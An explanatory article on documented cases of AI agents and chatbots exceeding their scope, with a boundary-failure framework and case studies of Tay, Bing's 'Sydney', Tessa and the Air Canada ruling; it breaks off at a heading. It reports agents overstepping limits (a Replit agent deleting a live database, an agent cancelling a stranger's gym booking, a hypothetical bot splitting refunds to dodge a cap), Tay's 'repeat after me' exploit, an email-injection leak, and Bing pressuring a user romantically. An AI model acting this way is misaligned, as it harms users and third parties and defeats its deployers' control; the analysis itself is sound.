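# Documented cases of AI agents and chatbots acting beyond their intended scope

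## What counts as acting beyond scope

An AI system acts beyond its scope when it says or does something outside the job its makers or users gave it. Chatbots have promised customers money that company policy did not allow. Software agents have deleted live databases, and some have broken into the computers of organisations unrelated to their task. The documented cases run from 2016 to the autumn of 2026. The later ones more often involve actions than words, because companies have since connected these programs to email, payments and source code.

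A system's scope is what it may say or do, for whom, and on which other systems. The developer, deployer or user can set this scope. The developer is the organisation that builds the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is whoever puts the model to use, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website or a programmer who runs an agent on a laptop. Sometimes one company is both.

### How a chatbot and an agent work

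Most current chatbots and agents run on a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a text. Other software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. In a chatbot, the deployer writes instructions, the software places them before the customer's message, and the model continues the combined text. The chatbot's output is a written or spoken answer, which has no effect until a person believes it or acts on it.

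An agent can use the same model as a chatbot, but the software around the model offers it tools to run commands, send messages, query databases or buy things. When the model's output contains a tool request in the agreed format, the software carries it out, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop can run for hours with nobody watching. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, split the surrounding software into a scaffold, which develops plans and proposes actions, and a harness, which controls the information, tools, permissions and network connections available to the model.

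No sharp line separates chatbots from agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks at how much work a system completes between human interventions. The deployer sets that amount, so the same model can fail at the same task in different ways at different companies.

What an agent can affect depends largely on its credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a computer system. Programmers commonly keep a live system that customers use, called production, and a separate copy for testing changes, called staging. If an agent working in staging has a credential for production, a mistake it makes during testing can damage the live system. Developers who want to observe a model without that risk put it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

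### Who sets limits, and what holds them in place

A boundary is any limit on scope. The developer sets some boundaries by training a model to refuse certain requests. The deployer sets more by writing instructions and choosing which tools and credentials to provide, and the user can narrow the scope further ("look at the code but change nothing"). The owner of a website or server that the agent reaches doesn't decide what the agent is for, but can forbid access or block it.

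All of these people can set a limit in words or in software. An instruction reaches the model as more text, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. A good model follows it most of the time, but nothing forces it to. A limit in software takes effect after the model has produced its output. Whatever that output is, a payment program can refuse a sum above a ceiling, and a database account can lack permission to delete anything.

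If a model obeys a spending rule in 99 of every 100 conversations where a customer pushes against it, it will break the rule in about ten of every 1,000 such conversations. The deployer cannot tell in advance which ten. Software checks fail in a different way, because they stop only what their programmer thought of.

### Three questions for every case

1. Did any limit cover the action? If none did, the case shows a *missing boundary*.
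2. Could anything besides the model's own compliance have stopped it? If somebody had set a limit and nothing else effective stood behind it, the case shows an *unenforced boundary*.
3. Did the deployer's own monitoring reveal the crossing in time to stop or undo it? If not, the case shows an *undetected crossing*.

A single case can involve several failures. An undetected crossing always involves another failure, because the system first had to get past a boundary or encounter none. In a long series of actions, the system can also encounter a missing boundary at one step and an unenforced one at the next. A software barrier with a hole counts as unenforced there. If a victim or a journalist has to tell the deployer what happened, the deployer's monitoring has failed, however quickly it then responds.

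These labels are an outside interpretation of the published facts. The companies, users and courts involved did not apply them, and some might dispute how a case is classified. Other analysts draw the lines elsewhere. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the term "boundary violation" for an agent that reached or acted beyond what users understood they had delegated. If a user clicks through a broad permission for a mailbox, expecting the agent only to read, and the agent deletes messages, that is a violation under their definition. Applying the three questions also shows that nobody had set a limit on deleting.

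Judging whether an agent exceeded its scope depends on incident records, but Wang and colleagues found that these rarely document details such as approval requirements or the actions available to the agent consistently enough to allow comparison. Outsiders therefore often rely on what the deployer chose to publish about enforcement and monitoring. The scope itself can be unwritten, and after an accident the deployer has an incentive to say it never intended the agent to act that way. Its earlier statements to customers are therefore better evidence of the intended scope than its later explanations.

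### A refund bot that pays 400 dollars

A hypothetical shop uses a bot to handle refunds. The owner wants it to pay at most 50 dollars on any order and to pass larger claims to staff. A customer complains about a 400-dollar coffee machine, and the bot pays the full 400. The same loss of control could happen in very different shops.

In one case, the owner has a 50-dollar rule in mind but has never stated it. The bot has instructions to settle complaints about faulty goods fairly, and the payment system accepts any sum, so this is a missing boundary. The owner reviews the day's payments that evening and cancels the transfer before the bank completes it.

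A more careful owner has instructed the bot never to refund more than 50 dollars, but the payment system still accepts any sum, so the limit is an unenforced boundary. After the customer argues for a while, the model outputs a request to pay 400 dollars, and the system sends the money. The owner again notices the payment in the evening and cancels it.

In another hypothetical shop, the payment system rejects any refund above 50 dollars. The bot requests 400, gets an error message, and then requests 50 dollars eight times. All eight payments go through because the system checks each payment separately, not the total for the order. The owner's alarm also covers only single refunds above 50 dollars, so it doesn't go off. The accountant finds the payments six weeks later, after the customer has closed the account. The boundary was unenforced because of the gap in the check, and the crossing was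 undetected. Of the three shops, only this one loses its 350 dollars.

Each case needs a different fix. If the owner never stated the rule, they need to write it down. If the rule was already in the instructions, sterner wording might help a little, but a cap in the payment system would help far more. To guard against the eight small payments, the owner needs a check and an alarm that both add up the refunds on each order.

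### Where the test comes from

Asking about limits rather than malfunctions is a practice that comes from safety engineering, especially from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that her field's traditional tools are based on the assumption that accidents start with a component that fails, and that computers have made this assumption inadequate. Software causes losses by doing what its developers intended in circumstances they had not thought through, rather than by wearing out.

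One of her examples is a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. The programmers were told to make the computer leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were. But catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the atmosphere. No part had failed, but the software lacked a rule that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst is added.

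Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints in her accident model, STAMP. A controller, human or automatic, sends commands to a process, receives feedback about its state and updates its understanding of the process. An accident means that some part of this loop failed. There may have been no constraint because nobody had identified the hazard, the controls may not have enforced an existing constraint, or the feedback may have been missing, late or wrong. The three questions come from these three kinds of failure. Leveson also has a separate category for commands that get lost or garbled on their way to the machine, which the three questions include under enforcement.

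A language model doesn't quite fit the scheme, because it can receive a clear order and still produce an output that violates it, whereas the reactor's computer followed its orders exactly. It is more like a human operator with a manual, and Leveson's model also allows for human controllers.

Software security has a narrower vocabulary for the same weak points. The American non-profit MITRE publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws. Two of its entries describe ways to leave a boundary unenforced. *CWE-862*, on missing authorisation, covers products that make no authorisation check when somebody tries to reach a resource or perform an action, such as the payment system that accepts any sum. *CWE-863*, on incorrect authorisation, covers products that make the check but get it wrong, such as the payment system that lets through eight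 payments of 50 dollars. *CWE-778*, on insufficient logging, covers products that do not record a security-critical event or leave out important details, which makes bad behaviour harder to detect and reconstruct.

The two authorisation entries depend on somebody having decided who may do what. If nobody has, Leveson's unidentified hazard is a closer match. MITRE recommends a "default deny" policy, which reduces the problem by having software refuse anything not expressly allowed. A gap in the rules then blocks an action instead of letting it through.

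An agent can also lack authorisation in a system that neither its user nor its deployer controls. Lu and Bengio retell a case that ABC News reported in Australia in August 2026. A man asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking service did not check whether the agent had the right to cancel other people's reservations, and the agent tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man immediately asked it to reverse the change, but it could not. He had never told it to leave other customers alone, presumably because it had not occurred to him.

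### Errors, attacks, misuse and demonstrations

Many AI errors occur within the system's intended scope. If a refund bot misreads a receipt and pays 40 dollars instead of 30, it has made an ordinary error in the job it was given. The distinction is less clear with chatbots. Giving the wrong opening hours is an ordinary error for a bot meant to provide them. But a wrong statement about what the company will pay can amount to a commitment the bot was not authorized to make, and a customer may be able to hold the company to it, as one did with Air Canada before a Canadian tribunal in 2024.

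In an attack, an outsider tries to turn the system against its owner, for instance by hiding commands in an email that the agent will read. In misuse, the person instructing the system wants the harmful result, and the system produces it. Both can expose weak limits, but someone other than the system supplied the aim. Public chatbots produce borderline cases, because some customers provoke them for fun. A company that opens a bot to the public has to expect this, so a bot that a customer talks into making an unauthorised offer has still gone beyond its scope, though an honest account of the case mentions the provocation.

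Researchers' demonstrations need separate treatment because they prove only that something can happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of agent failures, records how each event came to light and, separately, whether a real party suffered consequences. It compares two cases from 2025. In July, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. In June, researchers proved that a crafted email could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant leak data. The deletion destroyed real data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer from the email trick. The registry therefore counts the trick as a demonstrated capability, even though the title of a paper about it presents it as a real-world exploit.

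Where an event happened does not determine whether it counts as an incident either. Kumar and colleagues point out that a controlled test can still have real consequences for third parties. A developer's test that stays in its sandbox is a demonstration at most. If the agent escapes and enters a third party's server, that is an incident, even though the developer was only running a test.

### When the user permits and the site's owner forbids

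Sometimes the people with a say over an agent disagree about what it may do. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Amazon also objected that Perplexity chose not to send the identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon had therefore banned the agent but had no software that could enforce the ban. It sued in November 2025 under the main federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law.

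In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent off Amazon while the case went on. GeekWire's *Judge blocks Perplexity's AI bot from shopping on Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". The law firm Cooley concludes more generally in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) that once a website has prohibited AI agents, continued access may break the law even if the user has agreed to it.

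The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions, but only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. On that record, the court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with help from Perplexity's agent. According to The National Law Review, the court said it was not granting AI agents broad immunity. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

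The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is not quite a scope incident, because the agent did what its user asked and what Perplexity had built it to do. The only limit it crossed was Amazon's, and the companies disagree over who may set limits for a shopper's agent. The appeals judges had to decide who "accesses" a computer under a hacking statute, which does not settle whether the agent kept to its scope. The agent would have exceeded its scope if it had ordered a second blender that nobody asked for, whatever Amazon's rules said.

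## The first public chatbots, 2016 to 2023

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft had built Tay and ran it, so it had the right to limit what Tay posted, and nobody disputed this.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled the chatbot Tay on Wednesday 23 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Motherboard quotes its stated purpose, to "experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding". According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft gave Tay the manner of a young, good-natured American woman and meant its replies to amuse people. The project's website, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

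Within hours, Tay was repeating users' racist and political remarks, and then generating its own. Within a day, its posts included Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler. This was partly because a user could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay and it would post whatever came next (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016), so any stranger could write posts for a Microsoft account. Repetition doesn't explain the remarks Tay generated itself, but if Tay learned from its conversations, as promised on the website, it would have learned from the abusive ones too.

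Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours. On the Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On the Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised and put more of the blame on the company. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China that had never faced such abuse. XiaoIce's record may explain why the company felt ready, though it was poor evidence of what Twitter users would do.

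Tay is an example of an unenforced boundary, because Microsoft had some protection against abuse but the repeat command bypassed it. Detection was a smaller problem, since the posts were public and Microsoft stopped them in under a day, though people had already read them. On 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again while testing it, and the bot posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down a second time. Microsoft had decided to keep Tay offline, but nothing prevented the test version from posting to the live account.

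### Bing's two-hour conversation, February 2023

Seven years later, Microsoft released a far more capable chatbot for what looked like a narrower job. On 7 February 2023 it presented the new Bing, which added a chatbot running on OpenAI's technology to its search engine. Microsoft's post about the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, described a product for better search results, fuller answers and help with creative writing. Testers in more than 169 countries were already using it. The preview had no cap on conversations at launch, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

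By 14 February 2023, users were calling Microsoft's Bing chatbot "unhinged", according to *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023). It insisted to some testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they corrected it. It also repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

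The best-known exchange was a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, who published the transcript. *'I want to be alive 😈'* (Pringle, 2023) goes through it. Roose asked whether the chatbot had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a person. The chatbot said it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and listed destructive acts such as hacking websites and deleting data. It then gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the project, and declared that it loved him. When Roose answered that he was happily married, it replied that he was not in love with his spouse. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then returned to the subject of love.

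Roose had invited the dark material, but the chatbot's romantic advances were uninvited and he tried to stop them. The list of destructive acts had no effect outside the conversation. The chatbot could not send an email, which was one of the features testers were asking Microsoft to add.

Microsoft knew about the general problem before Roose's column appeared. GeekWire reported that the company published its first-week post on a Wednesday night and the column came out the next morning. Microsoft had learned from testers' feedback that trouble tended to start in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chat for "social entertainment".

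That Friday, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. It announced the limits in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier text. The chatbot also began declining many questions with a stock apology.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful" against about a million tester previews. That comparison understates the problem in long conversations, which were rare. Microsoft's figures show that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations reached 50 messages. The share of long conversations that went wrong would be more useful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the release was irresponsible for a product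 that would reach so many people, but he acknowledged that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors.

### Why a search assistant could talk about marriage

A scripted chatbot can give only replies that somebody has written, so it can't discuss marriage if nobody wrote a reply about it. A language model can compute a continuation for any text. It answers a message about a columnist's wife by the same process as a message about rakes, even if the product is called a search assistant. Its subjects are limited only if somebody adds a limit, such as a separate program that blocks messages on other topics before they reach the model.

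Microsoft had added some limits. The chatbot refused a request for jokes about religious or ethnic groups and cited its rules, and Microsoft wrote that some replies departed from "our designed tone". The tone was an unenforced boundary, since it evidently depended on the model's compliance. Subject and length are better classed as missing boundaries. Conversations had no length cap at launch, and Mehdi said the company had not expected hours-long conversations that veered into personal territory.

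Conversation length matters because the software sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. If the deployer's instructions take up 500 words and each turn adds 200, the instructions make up a third of the text after five turns but only 4% after 60. If most of the remaining text is about secret selves and love, the model is likely to produce more of the same. The instructions' share of the words does not exactly measure their influence on the output, but a decline in that influence over long conversations is consistent with what Microsoft reported.

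A cap on turns works well against this build-up. Ordinary software counts the turns, so a user can't persuade the chatbot to allow a sixth, and clearing the text removes any accumulated tone. But the cap doesn't limit the subject or prevent a bad reply in the first five turns, and a determined user could still hold ten short sessions a day. People doing long, legitimate searches also lose their conversation when the text is cleared.

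Wang and colleagues classify the Bing case as one of insufficient control, because Roose's attempts to redirect the chatbot failed. They add that the cap was a change to the product and gave the user no new control during the exchange. Roose could close the window but couldn't keep the chatbot on the subject of rakes. Microsoft later let users choose a style of reply, from "Precise" to "Creative". It also raised the cap to ten turns and then to 15, the length at which it had first identified problems. By then it must have been relying on its other changes or accepting some strange replies.

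### Tessa, the script that Cass changed

Unlike Bing's chatbot, Tessa was at first limited to responses written in advance. A research team that the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead built it to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* describes how Tessa took users through Body Positive, a set of eight ten-minute conversations condensed from an online therapy programme. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes how the team wrote the conversations by hand, including the responses, and refined them as users' messages came in. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Michigan Public that Tessa "couldn't go off the rails" because her team, which did not think AI was ready for these patients,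 had pre-programmed every response (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023).

In spring 2023 NEDA was closing its helpline after more than 20 years. On 31 March its chief executive, Liz Thompson, emailed the helpline's volunteers about a pivot to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa". A spokesperson later told Motherboard, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that Tessa was not a replacement, but Thompson's email is better evidence because it predates the controversy. The email suggests that NEDA was preparing to direct people to Tessa who would otherwise have called a human, some of them already ill.

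Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its suggestions included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, posted screenshots of similar advice, according to The Washington Times (2023). Dieters often get such advice, but Maxwell pointed out that focusing on weight loss feeds an eating disorder.

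NEDA learned of this from Maxwell. The Daily Dot reported that NEDA's communications vice-president first called her Instagram post "a flat out lie" in a comment, then asked for screenshots. NEDA suspended Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving them.

Both sides agree that Cass, the company that operated Tessa for NEDA, turned the scripted program into one that generated text. In 2022, Cass carried out what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". It included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could now produce sentences that no researcher had written.

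Rauws and Thompson disagreed about whether NEDA knew. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved. She told TheWrap that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming" (*Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*). Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised what this one did. Rauws also said that earlier in 2023 NEDA had reported an answer from the new feature that fell outside its guidelines. Thompson said she did not know which event he meant. Even if he is right, NEDA could have spotted a bad answer without knowing that a model had generated it.

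Some evidence complicates the account that Tessa followed a safe script until an update changed it. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. Rauws said that this text was scripted; Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever rule-based, because its makers had described a "proprietary AI algorithm" that helped deliver its responses. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" That reply proves little by itself, since a purely scripted program can also pick the wrong line, but such a program can't compose a calorie target that isn't in its script.

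Thompson also told VentureBeat, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that Tessa might have been attacked. She said that Cass had reported unusual activity and that NEDA had seen nothing like the weight-loss advice among Tessa's 5,289 users. An attack may have happened, but it doesn't explain Maxwell's conversation, which began with a question any visitor might ask.

Tessa's category under the three-question test changed with its upgrade. On Fitzsimmons-Craft's account, the original had a strongly enforced boundary because the program could not compose new text. The upgrade removed that boundary without anybody having to delete a rule. NEDA still had a policy against diet advice, but nothing effective held the new feature to it, so the boundary was now unenforced. The crossing was also undetected, because Maxwell had to report it, months after the upgrade. Cass could have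 tested the new version with ordinary questions about food and weight before releasing it. NEDA had less reason to run such a test if, as Thompson maintained, it still believed that experts had written every line.

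## The Air Canada refund case, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer a wrong answer about refunds. The customer kept a screenshot and brought a claim. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled on it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written evidence. His published reasons describe the dispute in detail but give almost no information about the chatbot.

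### A refund within 90 days

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel". According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

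Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask about the size of the discount and was given a figure of about 380 Canadian dollars per flight. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought a full-price ticket for the next day and, on 16 November, another for the flight home on the 18th.

Moffatt first applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days and a day before the return flight. Because the trip was not yet over, the request might have been in time even under the rule on the webpage, a possibility Rivers did not discuss.

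The two sides were still exchanging emails on 5 February 2023, when Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt claimed 880 dollars at the tribunal. Rivers ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour on 14 February 2024.

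### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a tort that applies when someone carelessly makes a false statement and another person loses money by relying on it. A tort is a civil wrong that can lead to compensation without a breach of contract. Rivers took the tort's five elements from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada ruling, and Moffatt had to show that each was more likely true than not.

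1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling a service to a consumer. It had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading.
2. **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own webpage, and the airline had already admitted to "misleading words". Rivers gave this element no separate discussion.
3. **Negligence.** Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.
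4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt trusted the chatbot, and Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.
5. **Resulting loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied. Moffatt had looked into the discount beforehand and pursued the refund diligently afterwards, which fitted that account.

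The finding of negligence has the least support. An error alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful company can still publish a mistake. Rivers reasoned that Air Canada had not explained why the webpage was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. These points help to show that Moffatt's trust was reasonable, but they do not concern how the airline wrote, tested or updated the chatbot's answers.

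Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, makes a similar criticism. He suggests that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, then argued that the wrong answer was not due to negligence. The airline gave the tribunal no such evidence.

### Why the airline's arguments failed

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, often attribute the "separate legal entity" theory to the airline itself, but the phrase is Rivers's interpretation of its argument. Taken literally, the airline's position was even broader, since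 it would also have covered mistakes by human staff.

Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether a customer got it from a fixed page or a chatbot.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024) is an email discussion of the ruling on a list for private-law scholars. Barry Allan wondered whether the airline had borrowed its idea from defamation cases, in which some courts have held that Google is not responsible for search results produced without human intervention. Kelvin Low thought Rivers had to be right. In his view, a company may use any technology, predictable or not, to make statements to customers, but should expect liability if the statements are false.

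Air Canada's argument that the correct rule was on its website was stronger, since the chatbot's answer linked to it. But a customer who has just received a clear deadline and the name of a form has little reason to look for a contradiction. Rivers put the burden of the discrepancy on the airline, which had published both versions.

The airline also relied on its Domestic Tariff, which contains terms of its contract with passengers. Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence because it described the relevant terms without supplying a copy. Whether the terms would have protected the airline remains unknown. Low asked whether they included an entire-agreement clause, which excludes promises made outside the written contract, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer. Sookman adds that Air Canada did not appear to rely on any disclaimer in its website's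 terms of use.

### From the ticket prices to 812.02 dollars

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. He measured the loss as the price paid minus the tickets' market value at the time of sale. He used the 380 dollars from the phone call as the market value. Air Canada had denied all of Moffatt's allegations in general terms but offered no other figure, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of a different fare.

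Moffatt had treated 380 dollars as the full price of each flight. Rivers treated it as the base fare and added the fixed charges and sales tax that would have applied to any ticket. His figures, in Canadian dollars, were as follows.

| | Vancouver to Toronto, as paid | Vancouver to Toronto, reduced | Toronto to Vancouver, as paid | Toronto to Vancouver, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base fare | 695.00 | 380.00 | 681.00 | 380.00 |
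| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 62.12 | 67.12 | 67.12 |
| Sales tax | 37.86 | 22.11 | 97.26 | 58.13 |
| Total given in the decision | 794.98 | 474.23 | 845.38 | 505.25 |

The two reduced totals add up to 979.48 dollars. Rivers subtracted this from the 1,630.36 he recorded as the price paid, which left damages of 650.88. He added 36.14 in interest, counted from 17 November 2022, and 125 in tribunal fees, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02. Air Canada wanted credit for a 200-dollar coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and the airline had no evidence that they had, so Rivers allowed no deduction.

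The calculation contains two errors of ten dollars each. The tickets cost 1,640.36 dollars in total, not 1,630.36, and the reduced outbound ticket comes to 464.23, not 474.23. Both errors favoured the airline, and without them the damages would have been 670.88 dollars. Moffatt had calculated the difference between the price paid and the price of two 380-dollar flights as 880.36 dollars, which was correct given the ticket prices, but Rivers changed it to 870.36.

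### Damages for a false statement

Rivers awarded Moffatt compensation for a loss caused by a careless false statement. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the fare rules. The award was roughly what the airline would have paid by honouring the chatbot's answer, and many reports describe the ruling as if Rivers had ordered the airline to honour it. DiSabatino (2024), in *Air Canada chatbot error shows liability implications of AI*, wrote that Air Canada had to "uphold a policy fabricated by its AI customer chatbot". The law firm Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* has a similar headline.

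Another passenger claiming negligent misrepresentation would have to prove that the airline had been careless and that they had relied on the chatbot's answer, whereas a passenger with a contractual right to a refund would not have to prove carelessness. A traveller who first consulted the chatbot after flying home could not say that its answer had led them to buy the tickets, even if it gave them exactly the same answer as Moffatt.

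Many reports also say that AI invented the answer, which the decision does not support either. Rivers noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline spokesperson later said it was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. The magazine concluded that the chatbot was not AI-driven. Sookman updated his commentary on the same basis, "assuming its accuracy".

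The spokesperson's description is plausible, since Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it was a company statement to the press that nobody tested at the tribunal. The description is consistent with older machine-learning software that matches a question to a prepared reply. In that case, an employee may have written the faulty sentence, perhaps from an outdated rule or the rule for some other refund. On the available evidence, the answer was probably not a language-model hallucination.

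### What connected the chatbot to the fare rules

Air Canada had a written rule on refunds after travel, but nothing in the decision indicates that it had a mechanism to keep the chatbot's answers consistent with that rule. The link let customers discover the mistake but could not stop the chatbot from making it. On this limited record, the airline appears to have set a rule without enforcing it on the chatbot.

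That label may not fit if an employee typed the wrong rule into a script, because the chatbot then did exactly what the airline had programmed it to do. The customer sees the same false statement whether the chatbot follows a script or uses a language model. The airline can easily fix a scripted chatbot by having it display the text of the policy page itself, so that no second version can fall out of date, but a language model would need more than that.

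Air Canada did not detect the mismatch between the chatbot's answer and its refund policy until Moffatt reported it. The airline admitted the mismatch 89 days after the conversation. Unlike Tay's public posts, the conversation was private. Nobody has reported how many other customers received the same answer, or how many gave up on a refund because they had no screenshot. An employee who asked the chatbot the most common refund questions and compared its replies with the policy pages would probably have found the error in an afternoon.

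### How much weight the ruling carries

The tribunal hears most small claims of up to 5,000 dollars in the province, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Steve Hedley, who started the email discussion that Paul Daly and colleagues joined, called *Moffatt* a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". An employee represented the airline, and it is unclear whether the employee had legal training. Daly pointed out that parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers, which may explain why a large company argued its case in so little depth. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed, according to Law360.

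In October 2025 the British Columbia Supreme Court ruled that claims over flight delays, cancellations and denied boarding belong with a federal agency rather than the tribunal. Moffatt's claim was in none of these categories, as it concerned misleading information about a fare. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *BC Court Decision on the CRT's Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes* reports that a passengers' organisation has appealed the ruling.

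Sookman considers the principle in *Moffatt* an old one. In 1972, for instance, an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its pre-programmed computer had issued. The court reasoned that a computer works only from the information and directions its human programmers supply, which is harder to say of a language model. Sookman concludes that if Air Canada's chatbot was an ordinary program, the ruling gives no insight into how the law will treat AI-powered chatbots.

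The case also leaves open who should pay when a company buys its chatbot from another company. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, asked in National Magazine whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to consumers it has no contract with. Kirsten Thompson of the law firm Dentons compared the likely dispute to one in which an employer blames a staffing agency for a bad temp and the agency blames the employer's training. Lucia Dorian of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts, at least at first, to put the risk on companies that use the technology, particularly in disputes with consumers.

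### Later rulings in Germany and China

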